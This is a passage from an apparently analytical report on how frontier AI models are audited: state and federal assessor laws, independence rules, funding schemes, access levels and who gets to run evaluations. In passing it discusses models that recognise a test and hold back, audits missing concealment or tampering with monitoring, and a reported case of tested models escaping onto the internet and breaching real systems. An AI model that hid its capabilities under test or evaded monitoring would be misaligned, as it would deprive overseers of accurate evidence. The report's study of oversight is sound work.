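These criteria let the agency decide how much expertise is "sufficient". The agency must convene working groups to advise on the standards, which must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups are a sensible source of technical knowledge, and rival companies may check one another's attempts to weaken the rules. But the companies also share an interest in lenient assessors.

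No developer has to use a recognised organisation. An earlier version of the law gave developers a strong reason to do so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a model certified by an approved body injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard counts only as relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to volunteer, but it also reduces the danger that they will seek out a lenient certifier to protect themselves in court.

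AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only tests what a model can do would probably not have to register.

To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, the standards it uses and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It does not have to pass an examination, but the people assigned to each audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit". The state publishes the register with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, although customers may well treat it as one.

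The independence rules are the most detailed in any of the state laws. An auditor may not take a job if the auditor has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity". Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as one. Auditors may not check their own work, and nobody may audit an activity for which they had material responsibility at the same company in the previous 12 months.

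An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends, which gives them a reason to be lenient during it.

The law treats licensed accountants separately, deeming them to satisfy its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have more experience than anyone else in keeping auditors independent. But their standards were developed for a different subject, so an accounting firm could meet them and still lack people who understand what can go wrong in training a model.

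The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. Its representative argued that there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to audits of doubtful quality. The later start date gives the state time to develop standards, but the first Illinois audits will happen a year before California's register has to open. The register also concerns audits under California's laws, not Illinois's.

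### Connecticut's pilot and the proposals in Congress

Connecticut is trying the idea on a small scale. HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and Kalkar and colleagues report that those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases.

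The pilot could produce useful evidence if the state had two of the five organisations assess the same system independently. Large differences in their findings would show that official recognition did not yet guarantee consistent results. Virginia has been more cautious, ordering only a study. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects that study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027, but the group has advised legislators on such laws and supports them.

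Two proposals in Congress would create a national system for licensing assessors. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have private organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce, of which CAISI is part. CAISI would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

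Under both proposals, the government would decide which private organisations to license as assessors, and those organisations would do most of the testing. Two audits a year would suit the pace of development better than one, since leading laboratories release new models about every two months.

The discussion draft would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without protection, a small assessor might be afraid to criticise a company that could afford to sue it. But as Kalkar and colleagues summarise the draft, the immunity would also cover an assessor that carelessly approved a dangerous model. A narrower rule could protect honest criticism while leaving assessors liable for serious negligence. The draft would also override some state AI laws, though it's unclear whether that would include the Illinois audit.

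| Rule | Who recognises the assessor | Is assessment compulsory? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, internal teams | The provider, using the Code's criteria | For providers that follow the Code | Throughout the model's life |
| EU Code, external evaluators | The provider, using the Code's criteria | For providers that follow the Code, with two exemptions | As part of the full risk assessment |
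| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Yes, if the Commission orders it | Case by case |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No outside assessment | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, using the law's criteria | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Not applicable |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency registers auditors | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Not applicable |
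| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | During the pilot |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Audits of frontier models | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Yes, for very large frontier developers | Twice a year |

The rules in force that require regular outside assessment let the company choose the assessor. The American laws that give the state a say in that choice do not require anyone to have an assessment. The two federal proposals would require assessment and give the government a say in who does it, but neither is law.

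### Researchers and affected people

The case for a wider group of assessors is that people notice different things. An expert in cyberattacks may never ask whether a blind person can use a product safely, or how a benefits office will act on a wrong answer. Academic researchers can also study questions that neither companies nor governments want to ask. Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, has proposed testing AI tools in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where people use them.

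The laws mostly treat outside groups and members of the public as advisers or witnesses, which doesn't entitle them to carry out an assessment. California's agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups about its criteria. Members of the public can report a misbehaving auditor in California or a safety incident in Illinois.

EU law goes further for researchers, who can join the scientific panel. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets qualified researchers request data from large online platforms. They must show that the access is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research", and a platform can propose another way to meet the request. A similar rule for AI would recognise a researcher for one project, without requiring them to become a general-purpose auditor.

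Affected people are better placed to judge some risks than others. Job applicants can explain how a rejection by software affected them, but they cannot usually tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. It would make sense for affected people to help choose the questions and interpret the results of assessments that concern their lives, alongside the specialists who run the tests.

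### Can an assessor be both expert and independent?

Many people learn how the largest models work by building them. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading companies and the contractors they already use. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. People who share friends, employers and ideas about which risks matter may overlook the same problems, even if nobody pays them to.

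The Carnegie report illustrates how quickly people move into industry or government. By the time it appeared, one of its authors had joined Anthropic, another had joined a California state agency, and Ball, who had advised on it, had joined OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of bias in the report. Experience in both government and industry can be valuable, and a rule barring everyone with industry connections would exclude a good deal of expertise.

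How many qualified people an independence rule excludes depends on how it defines independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 120 people outside the leading companies can test models for a certain danger. Of these, 75 once worked for one of five leading developers, 15 for each. Five of each 15 left within the last year. A 12-month rule like California's would exclude at most five people from an audit of any one developer, leaving at least 115. A rule excluding anyone who had ever worked for any of the five would leave 45.

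Requiring independence from the audited company is therefore much easier than requiring independence from the industry. The narrower rule deals with the most obvious conflicts, such as someone judging a system they helped build, but not with assumptions shared across the industry or the hope of a future job. Banning auditors from joining the audited company for a year afterwards would reduce the second problem, though it might also discourage some good people from becoming auditors.

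Teams can combine qualities that few individuals have. A team might include a former developer who knows where problems tend to go unnoticed, a specialist in the danger being assessed who has never worked in AI, and a lead auditor with no ties to the industry. Kalkar and colleagues would allow several organisations to work together in this way if one remained accountable for the result.

The Illinois law allows something similar, since an audit firm can hire technical experts. But its ban on financial interests applies to the developer and the third party it retains. If a hired expert owned shares in the developer, the report would have to disclose that conflict, but the law does not clearly disqualify the expert. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that bars anyone who holds shares in the company, or has an immediate relative who does, from the assessment.

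Political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to handle. An assessor who is convinced that AI will destroy humanity, or that such fears are absurd, may pursue some evidence and neglect the rest. Nobody has a good way to screen for this, and a government that tried might choose assessors who agreed with it. It would help if assessors recorded their planned tests in advance, because readers could see whether the tests were changed after the results came in.

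### When the developer chooses and pays

At present, the leading companies mostly decide whether to have an outside evaluation, who does it and on what terms, including how much time the evaluator gets and what it may publish. Illinois and California both forbid payment that depends on the result, but an assessor can still expect more work if the client is happy. There are few potential clients, so losing one could be very damaging. An assessor whose income came equally from five developers could lose 20% of it over one harsh report, without anyone breaking either state's payment rule.

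In defence of private audits, the Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud became known. By this reasoning, an auditor should fear a scandal more than losing a client.

Kalkar and colleagues point to a less encouraging case, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, even though the agencies also had reputations to protect.

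Reputation works best when customers can find out fairly soon that an auditor was wrong. A company that hides its debts will eventually run out of money, but a model that an assessor wrongly approved might cause no serious harm for years, or the developer might replace it before it does. The rating agencies therefore seem the closer comparison, at least for rare catastrophes.

### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose separating payment for an assessment from the choice of assessor. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both the companies and the assessors would assign an assessor to each job. Assessors would submit evaluation plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an assessor over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could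 not pick a replacement.

The fund would pay in stages as the assessor completed the agreed work, with no bonus for a favourable result or a long list of faults. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating disputed tests and investigating incidents. Other parts would pay for training, better methods, public reports and administration.

Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate the total. Suppose that ten developers each needed two assessments a year at $2 million each, and that the other activities added 50%:

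10 × 2 × $2 million × 1.5 = $60 million a year

If the developers paid equal shares, each would owe $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. Smaller companies would pay less if fees were proportional to revenue. If the ten developers together earned $200 billion, the rate would be 0.03%, so a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $150,000 and one with $50 billion would pay $15 million. The public would not have to pay for the assessments, but the state would still need to supervise the fund.

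The arrangement has not been tried for AI, and the precedents match it only partly. American companies pay compulsory fees to the body that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by a government agency, not by competing private firms. The closest precedent is in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. But this power is for investigating particular firms, and the regulator can also let the firm appoint the expert.

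A fund would also shift the problem of influence to its administrator. Companies might lobby over the administrator's appointment or the criteria for choosing plans, and assessors who depended on the fund for all their work might avoid displeasing the administrator. Rotation and published reasons for each choice would help. Despite these risks, an administrator with no stake in the result would clearly be better than letting the company under assessment choose.

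### Proficiency tests

Formal qualifications do not show how well someone will evaluate a model. Forensic laboratories have a similar problem, and they test their staff on sample cases with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI evaluators, ideally mixing some of the samples into routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. Certified evaluators might have to requalify regularly, as holders of a common privacy credential do every two years.

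For AI, a sample case might be a model in which the examiners had planted flaws. A short test would give a fair number of wrong results. If candidates had to find at least eight of ten flaws, a strong evaluator who normally finds 90% would fail about 7% of the time, and a weak one who normally finds 60% would pass about 17% of the time. Longer tests would separate them better but cost more.

If 300 evaluators took a $10,000 test every two years, the fees would come to $1.5 million a year. If $40 million a year were spent on real assessments, with one hidden test for every 20 of them, the hidden tests would cost another $2 million a year, because each takes as much work as a real assessment. Hidden tests would also be hard to arrange, since evaluators who visit a developer and interview its staff would probably notice a fake model.

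No accepted criteria yet exist for certifying AI evaluators, and no institution is accredited to certify them. Even with certification, a proficiency test would show only that someone can apply a method correctly, and the method itself may be poor. Flaws planted for a test may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of what each method can detect, and want assessors to say when no reliable method exists for a question. Under that rule, an honest report on some of the most serious dangers might have to leave the main question unanswered.

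### A body that grants and withdraws recognition

Under the third proposal, an outside body would decide which organisations qualify and keep checking them. It would recognise each for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to examine classroom software could not automatically test a model's hacking abilities. It would inspect a sample of finished assessments, choosing some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. An assessor whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the work at its own expense, and could lose its recognition for serious or repeated failures.

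The body would not assess models itself, because it would then be judging its own competitors. It could be outside government. In the United States, for example, a non-profit organisation accredits engineering degrees, with published criteria, regular reviews and a right of appeal.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate, based on an earlier version of the bill, that running the register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover all of that, 50 auditors would pay $100,000 to $200,000 each, while 500 would pay $10,000 to $20,000. A small research group might not be able to afford the higher fees, so registration could reduce the number of auditors, although it is meant to improve their quality.

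A body that inspected assessors' work and checked their security would probably cost more than a register. Meta initially gave $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post. Judging by that figure, a standalone inspection body could cost tens of millions of dollars a year, though the board does different work.

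The body would also need proven tests of competence and valid methods to decide whom to recognise, and neither exists yet. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what it can already check, such as technical expertise, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, and adding requirements as evaluation improves. That is reasonable, provided the body states plainly on the first certificates how little it checked. Otherwise a company could present recognition based mainly on good paperwork as proof that its assessor can find a dangerous ability.

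## What assessing a large model requires and who is left out

An officially recognized assessor still needs access to the model, computing power, time, people who understand the danger in question, a secure place to run the tests, and permission to publish the results. For most models above the compute thresholds, the developer controls access and can set conditions on much of the rest.

### What an assessor can learn from outside

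With black-box access, an assessor sends requests to a model and reads its answers, usually through the same interface that the developer sells to customers. This can be enough to show that a model is dangerous without inspecting its parameters, for example if it writes a program that breaks into a well-defended server.

Black-box tests are much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an assessor sends 3,000 varied requests for help with an attack, and the model refuses them all. A model that gave in to one such request in 1,000 would still pass this test about 5% of the time:

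0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

The assessor can be fairly confident that the model answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests, but a service that received a million a day might still answer hundreds. Attackers also keep rewording a request until it works, so they would probably succeed more often than the assessor estimated.

A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may or may not be able to do the task. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. This avoids underestimating the model's abilities but may overestimate them. An assessor who can query a version without safeguards can test whether the model can do the task.

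With white-box access, an assessor can read and change the model's parameters and record its internal activity while it answers. This allows the assessor to:

- retrain the model briefly on dangerous material, to find out what a thief could get from it once the safeguards were gone;
- calculate which changes to a request push the model towards a forbidden answer, and so search for failures directly;
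- look for internal signs that the model recognises a test and is holding back.

Grey-box access covers the cases in between, in which the developer shows the assessor some of the internals.

Even with full white-box access, researchers cannot prove that a model is safe, because they can interpret only a little of its internal activity. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the danger of people losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Researchers also cannot learn from the parameters how well the company guards them or what other models it has.

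### Computing power, time and security

Testing takes far less computation than training. Ten attempts at TLO, the simulated company network, with 100 million tokens each come to a billion tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about one part in 47,000 of the model's training compute. Holding the model in memory is harder. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need at least 11 chips, which would cost about $16,000 a month at Clark's rental price of $2 an hour per chip. A university could pay that to study an open model such as Llama, but white-box access to a private model also requires the developer's agreement.

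A thorough assessment also needs several kinds of specialist, so in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors.

Developers have good reason to worry about security when they give outsiders access, since a leaked model cannot be recalled. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a separate team examines secret documents in an isolated environment and stays out of decisions where the information could create a conflict. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices or on devices that the developer monitors. The environment should also prevent the developer from seeing the tests, since it could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that were not in commercial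 use.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in 2026, misconfigured tests let Anthropic's models reach the open internet and break into real organisations' systems. Assessors therefore need to be able to contain the tests they run. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, expects rising security requirements to make it harder for outsiders to get access to models.

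### The AEF-1 conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of outside evaluators, published a standard in 2025 called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise it, a credible independent evaluation needs:

- access that lets the evaluator put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally access to its internals;
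- enough computing power to repeat tests and follow up unexpected results;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- the evaluator's own control over what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

The standard also covers openness about methods. It applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition this year and lose access to the company's next model.

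Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. He writes that the employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor but may still be under a competitor's control. He thinks the standard makes evaluators captured by the industry look independent.

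The gaps he lists are worth closing, and California's law on auditors already deals with recent employment. His other main complaint is that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. A disclosure rule can't fix this, because every evaluator who needs a company's permission has this incentive, including one with no shares, no former employer in the industry and no job offer.

### Four levels of assurance

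Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Access | Time and cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box queries to several versions, with some safeguards switched on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
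| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of compute use and decisions; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
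| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced. When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and the two higher levels no earlier than 2027, if at all.

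Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument concerns audits that are correct but misleading. An auditor might spend three weeks testing a company's best-known product and truthfully report no evidence that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack. Meanwhile, the company's engineers might be using a more capable, less restricted model that the auditor never saw. The company might also connect the tested product to a new tool a week later. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid trigger, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law, would suit this approach.

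The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profits that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits. The cost would be modest for developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and AAL-1 audits of all of them would cost $10 million to $19 million in total. Each audit would add roughly 4 to 9% to the $7 million computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. But few academic groups could carry out a $1 million audit without the developer's money, and AAL-3 would require the money to come from someone other than the developer.

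### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can get adequate access on its own terms and keep it, a question that comes before any such standard. They divide power over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. The first is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers, and the second is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. They then look at the terms of access, whether the resources were adequate, and how independent the evaluators were.

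Researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Project | What the team did | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test | Kenya's AI safety institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
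| Joint test of AI agents | Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Uhura | Translated two tests into six languages and gave them to commercial models | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three tests into 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
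| InkubaLM | Built and tested a small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Trained and tested speech recognition for two languages | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Tested models on the sentiment of tweets in five languages | African-led | African-led | High |
| HealthBench critique | Criticised OpenAI's test of medical knowledge | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
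| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Georgia Tech and Google study | Tested medical models on African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Tested an image model on scans from five countries | External | External | Not assessed |

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached high independence. Sunbird, in Uganda, used about 20 hours on advanced chips, paid for by a foundation grant. At Clark's price, that computing would cost about $40. The SAfriSenti team, at South African universities, used its own machines and some paid cloud services, and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. Neither project tested a model close in size to those the thresholds cover.

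The teams that did test leading commercial models depended on the companies. Uhura's team used free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked at the company. The team could see only the models' answers. IrokoBench drew on five short-term sources of support. None of the access programmes behind the projects offered long-term support that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones made public its rules on what researchers could publish. No project had documented access to a commercial model before its release, so the findings came too late to affect release decisions.

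Adan and colleagues call the position of teams like Uhura's "dependent innovation", because they lead the design but cannot run or continue the work without someone else's resources. They use "extractive collaboration" for cases where outsiders controlled both the design and the resources. In the Barcelona study, for example, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a need for expensive hardware does not explain why the hospitals were left out of the analysis.

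None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's conditions. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

Their main finding is that control over design alone never produced more than partial independence. They concede that their definitions partly build in the link between independence and infrastructure, but the definitions guarantee this result, because they rate a project "partial" if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. The useful evidence is how many projects depended on such infrastructure and on what terms they got their resources.

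The coding also involves judgement. A foundation grant counts as the evaluator's own resource, but company credits do not, because the foundation cannot withdraw the grant at will during the funded period. That is reasonable, but Sunbird still needs a new grant to continue. If grants were treated like credits, only SAfriSenti would count as having full control of both design and infrastructure.

### Who ran the models in three joint tests

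To find out whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The network published three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States missed the last one, so there are 29 records.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
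|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Gave input on analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No documented role | Led and ran models | Translation and analysis |
| Australia | No documented role | Designed parts and ran models | Designed parts and ran models |
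| France | No documented role | Designed parts | Designed parts and ran models |
| South Korea | No documented role | Translation and analysis | Designed parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | No documented role | Gave input on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No documented role | Translation and analysis | Translation and analysis |
| Kenya | No documented role | Annotation and analysis | Designed parts |

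The report on the first test names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. In the other 22, institutes ran models in all eight cases where they led and in only five of the 14 where they did not.

Kenya took on more of the test design over time, but no more of the testing itself. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July they wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing, adding risks that mattered in their region, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the July test, only Kenya's had no documented model runs.

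Canada also had no documented model runs in any of the tests, so national income cannot fully explain the division of work. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, but public documents do not record how the institutes divided the tasks. A report may also describe its leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's, so some model runs may have gone undocumented.

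Adan and colleagues also point out that, in the July test, the scoring software disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's institute had no control over the scoring. They do not claim that this caused the errors, and there is reason for caution because the scoring software in the February test did worst on Japanese (18.9% disagreement), although Japan co-led the multilingual part and ran its own tests.

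The sample is small, and the two sets of evidence overlap because two of the joint tests are also among the twelve African projects. Still, the records clearly show a division between institutes that run models and institutes that help with the content, whatever the reason. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant should lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including its scoring, get direct access to models and computing, and have the right to publish separately and reuse the tests. According to the public record, Kenya had none of these in full.

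### How much of this the thresholds cause

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds concentrate authority over AI risk in a few firms. The study by Adan and colleagues shows that authority is concentrated among those who control models and computing, but it gives little reason to think thresholds are the cause.

All three joint tests took place before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and before any of the American state laws took effect, so those rules could not have determined which institutes ran the models. Biden's order was in force during the first test, but it did not determine this either.

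The same division of work also appeared with a model below the thresholds. In the February 2025 test, Singapore ran two open models, one of which was Google's Gemma 2 27B. Google trained it on 13 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about:

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute was about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its parameters were public, so no company could refuse access. The organisers of the test still concentrated the model runs in a few institutes.

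Secrecy, cost and company control would all remain problems under a capability threshold, and assessors would need access even earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Under any threshold, the companies decide when an outside assessment is appropriate unless a law takes that decision away from them.

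Thresholds may even widen outside evaluators' access to models. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider has to look for outside evaluators only if its model is above the threshold or the Commission has designated it.

A compute threshold itself concentrates assessment work among a few organisations, because it directs public money and official attention to models that few others can examine closely. An institute that is good at testing small systems for local languages gains nothing from a law about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Rules triggered by how a model is used would create more work for such groups. Researchers could measure the threshold's effect by comparing who tested models just above and just below 10^25 operations, before and after the EU's duties began, but nobody appears to have done so.

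### Legal protection and public computing

Researchers who probe a model without the developer's consent risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. At an October 2024 workshop, Deb Raji, a researcher with auditing experience, named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the main barriers, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). Many speakers supported a "safe harbour", a legal or contractual promise not to punish research done in good faith.

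Software security already has protections like this, along with channels for reporting flaws and payments for finding them. AI researchers need similar protections because the most useful tests can look like attacks. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described getting models to reveal personal information from their training data and stealing parts of a commercial model. A researcher at a small university who tried either might reasonably fear a lawsuit.

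Brundage and colleagues would limit the safe harbour to auditors who follow established good practice, so that it does not protect careless ones. This condition is sensible, but Adan and colleagues note that well-resourced organisations have drafted most of the standards so far, including AEF-1. A safe harbour that required full compliance with such a standard would exclude many of the people who most need protection. A better condition would cover conduct, such as reporting flaws privately first and not keeping personal data.

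A safe harbour would mostly help people with black-box access. It would not require any company to show them a model's internals or let them test the model before release.

Public computing resources would help researchers assess a different group of models, those with publicly available parameters. Keeping 11 H100s running all year, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B, would cost about $190,000, so a government could support ten research groups for about $2 million a year. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but no dedicated computing on the public record, so this would fill that gap. Researchers would also no longer have to rely on company credits that expire. But they still couldn't run models whose developers keep the parameters private, and would have to assess them through the developer's interface and on its terms.

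### Testing by governments

A government can require a company to give it access to a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and request corrective measures, as well as evaluate models itself. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves room for dispute about what else is covered. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, draft rules from April 2026 specified that access includes the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The institute welcomed the draft because testing through an interface alone cannot reveal some systemic risks, and because clear rules would make long legal battles less likely.

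If the final rules keep those powers, the Commission could in principle get the white-box access that AAL-3 requires, but it would still need the staff to use that access.

Government testing is much weaker where it depends on companies' goodwill. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic may have had ordinary commercial reasons. The UK institute led or co-led all three joint tests, so if a company can leave it out, less established assessors have little chance of getting access.

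Martino Lena also argues that access will not be enough, because many safety decisions, such as when to stop testing, are value judgements that companies present as technical ones. She wants the Commission's AI Office to publish a list of the points where such judgements arise, so that companies would have to explain each one. Outsiders without access could then at least compare the companies' explanations.

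Governments can also concentrate authority among themselves, as the joint tests show. The institutes' network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to AISI, the UK institute. Common methods will make results easier to compare, but Kenya's staff would still need a model to run.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. These "embedded" evaluators would follow a model's development instead of testing it briefly before release. Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

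More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let the evaluators say where they disagreed with each other or with the company's staff. They wrote that evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

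Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, does not meet that last condition. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly, so the arrangement could not count as AAL-3 however much access Faculty gets. Anthropic has discussed pilots that non-profits would fund themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

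METR has a stronger claim to independence, and in October Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He said large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people cannot cover a whole company, but they can investigate a few important questions in far more depth than someone with only black-box access.

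The main dispute has been over publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

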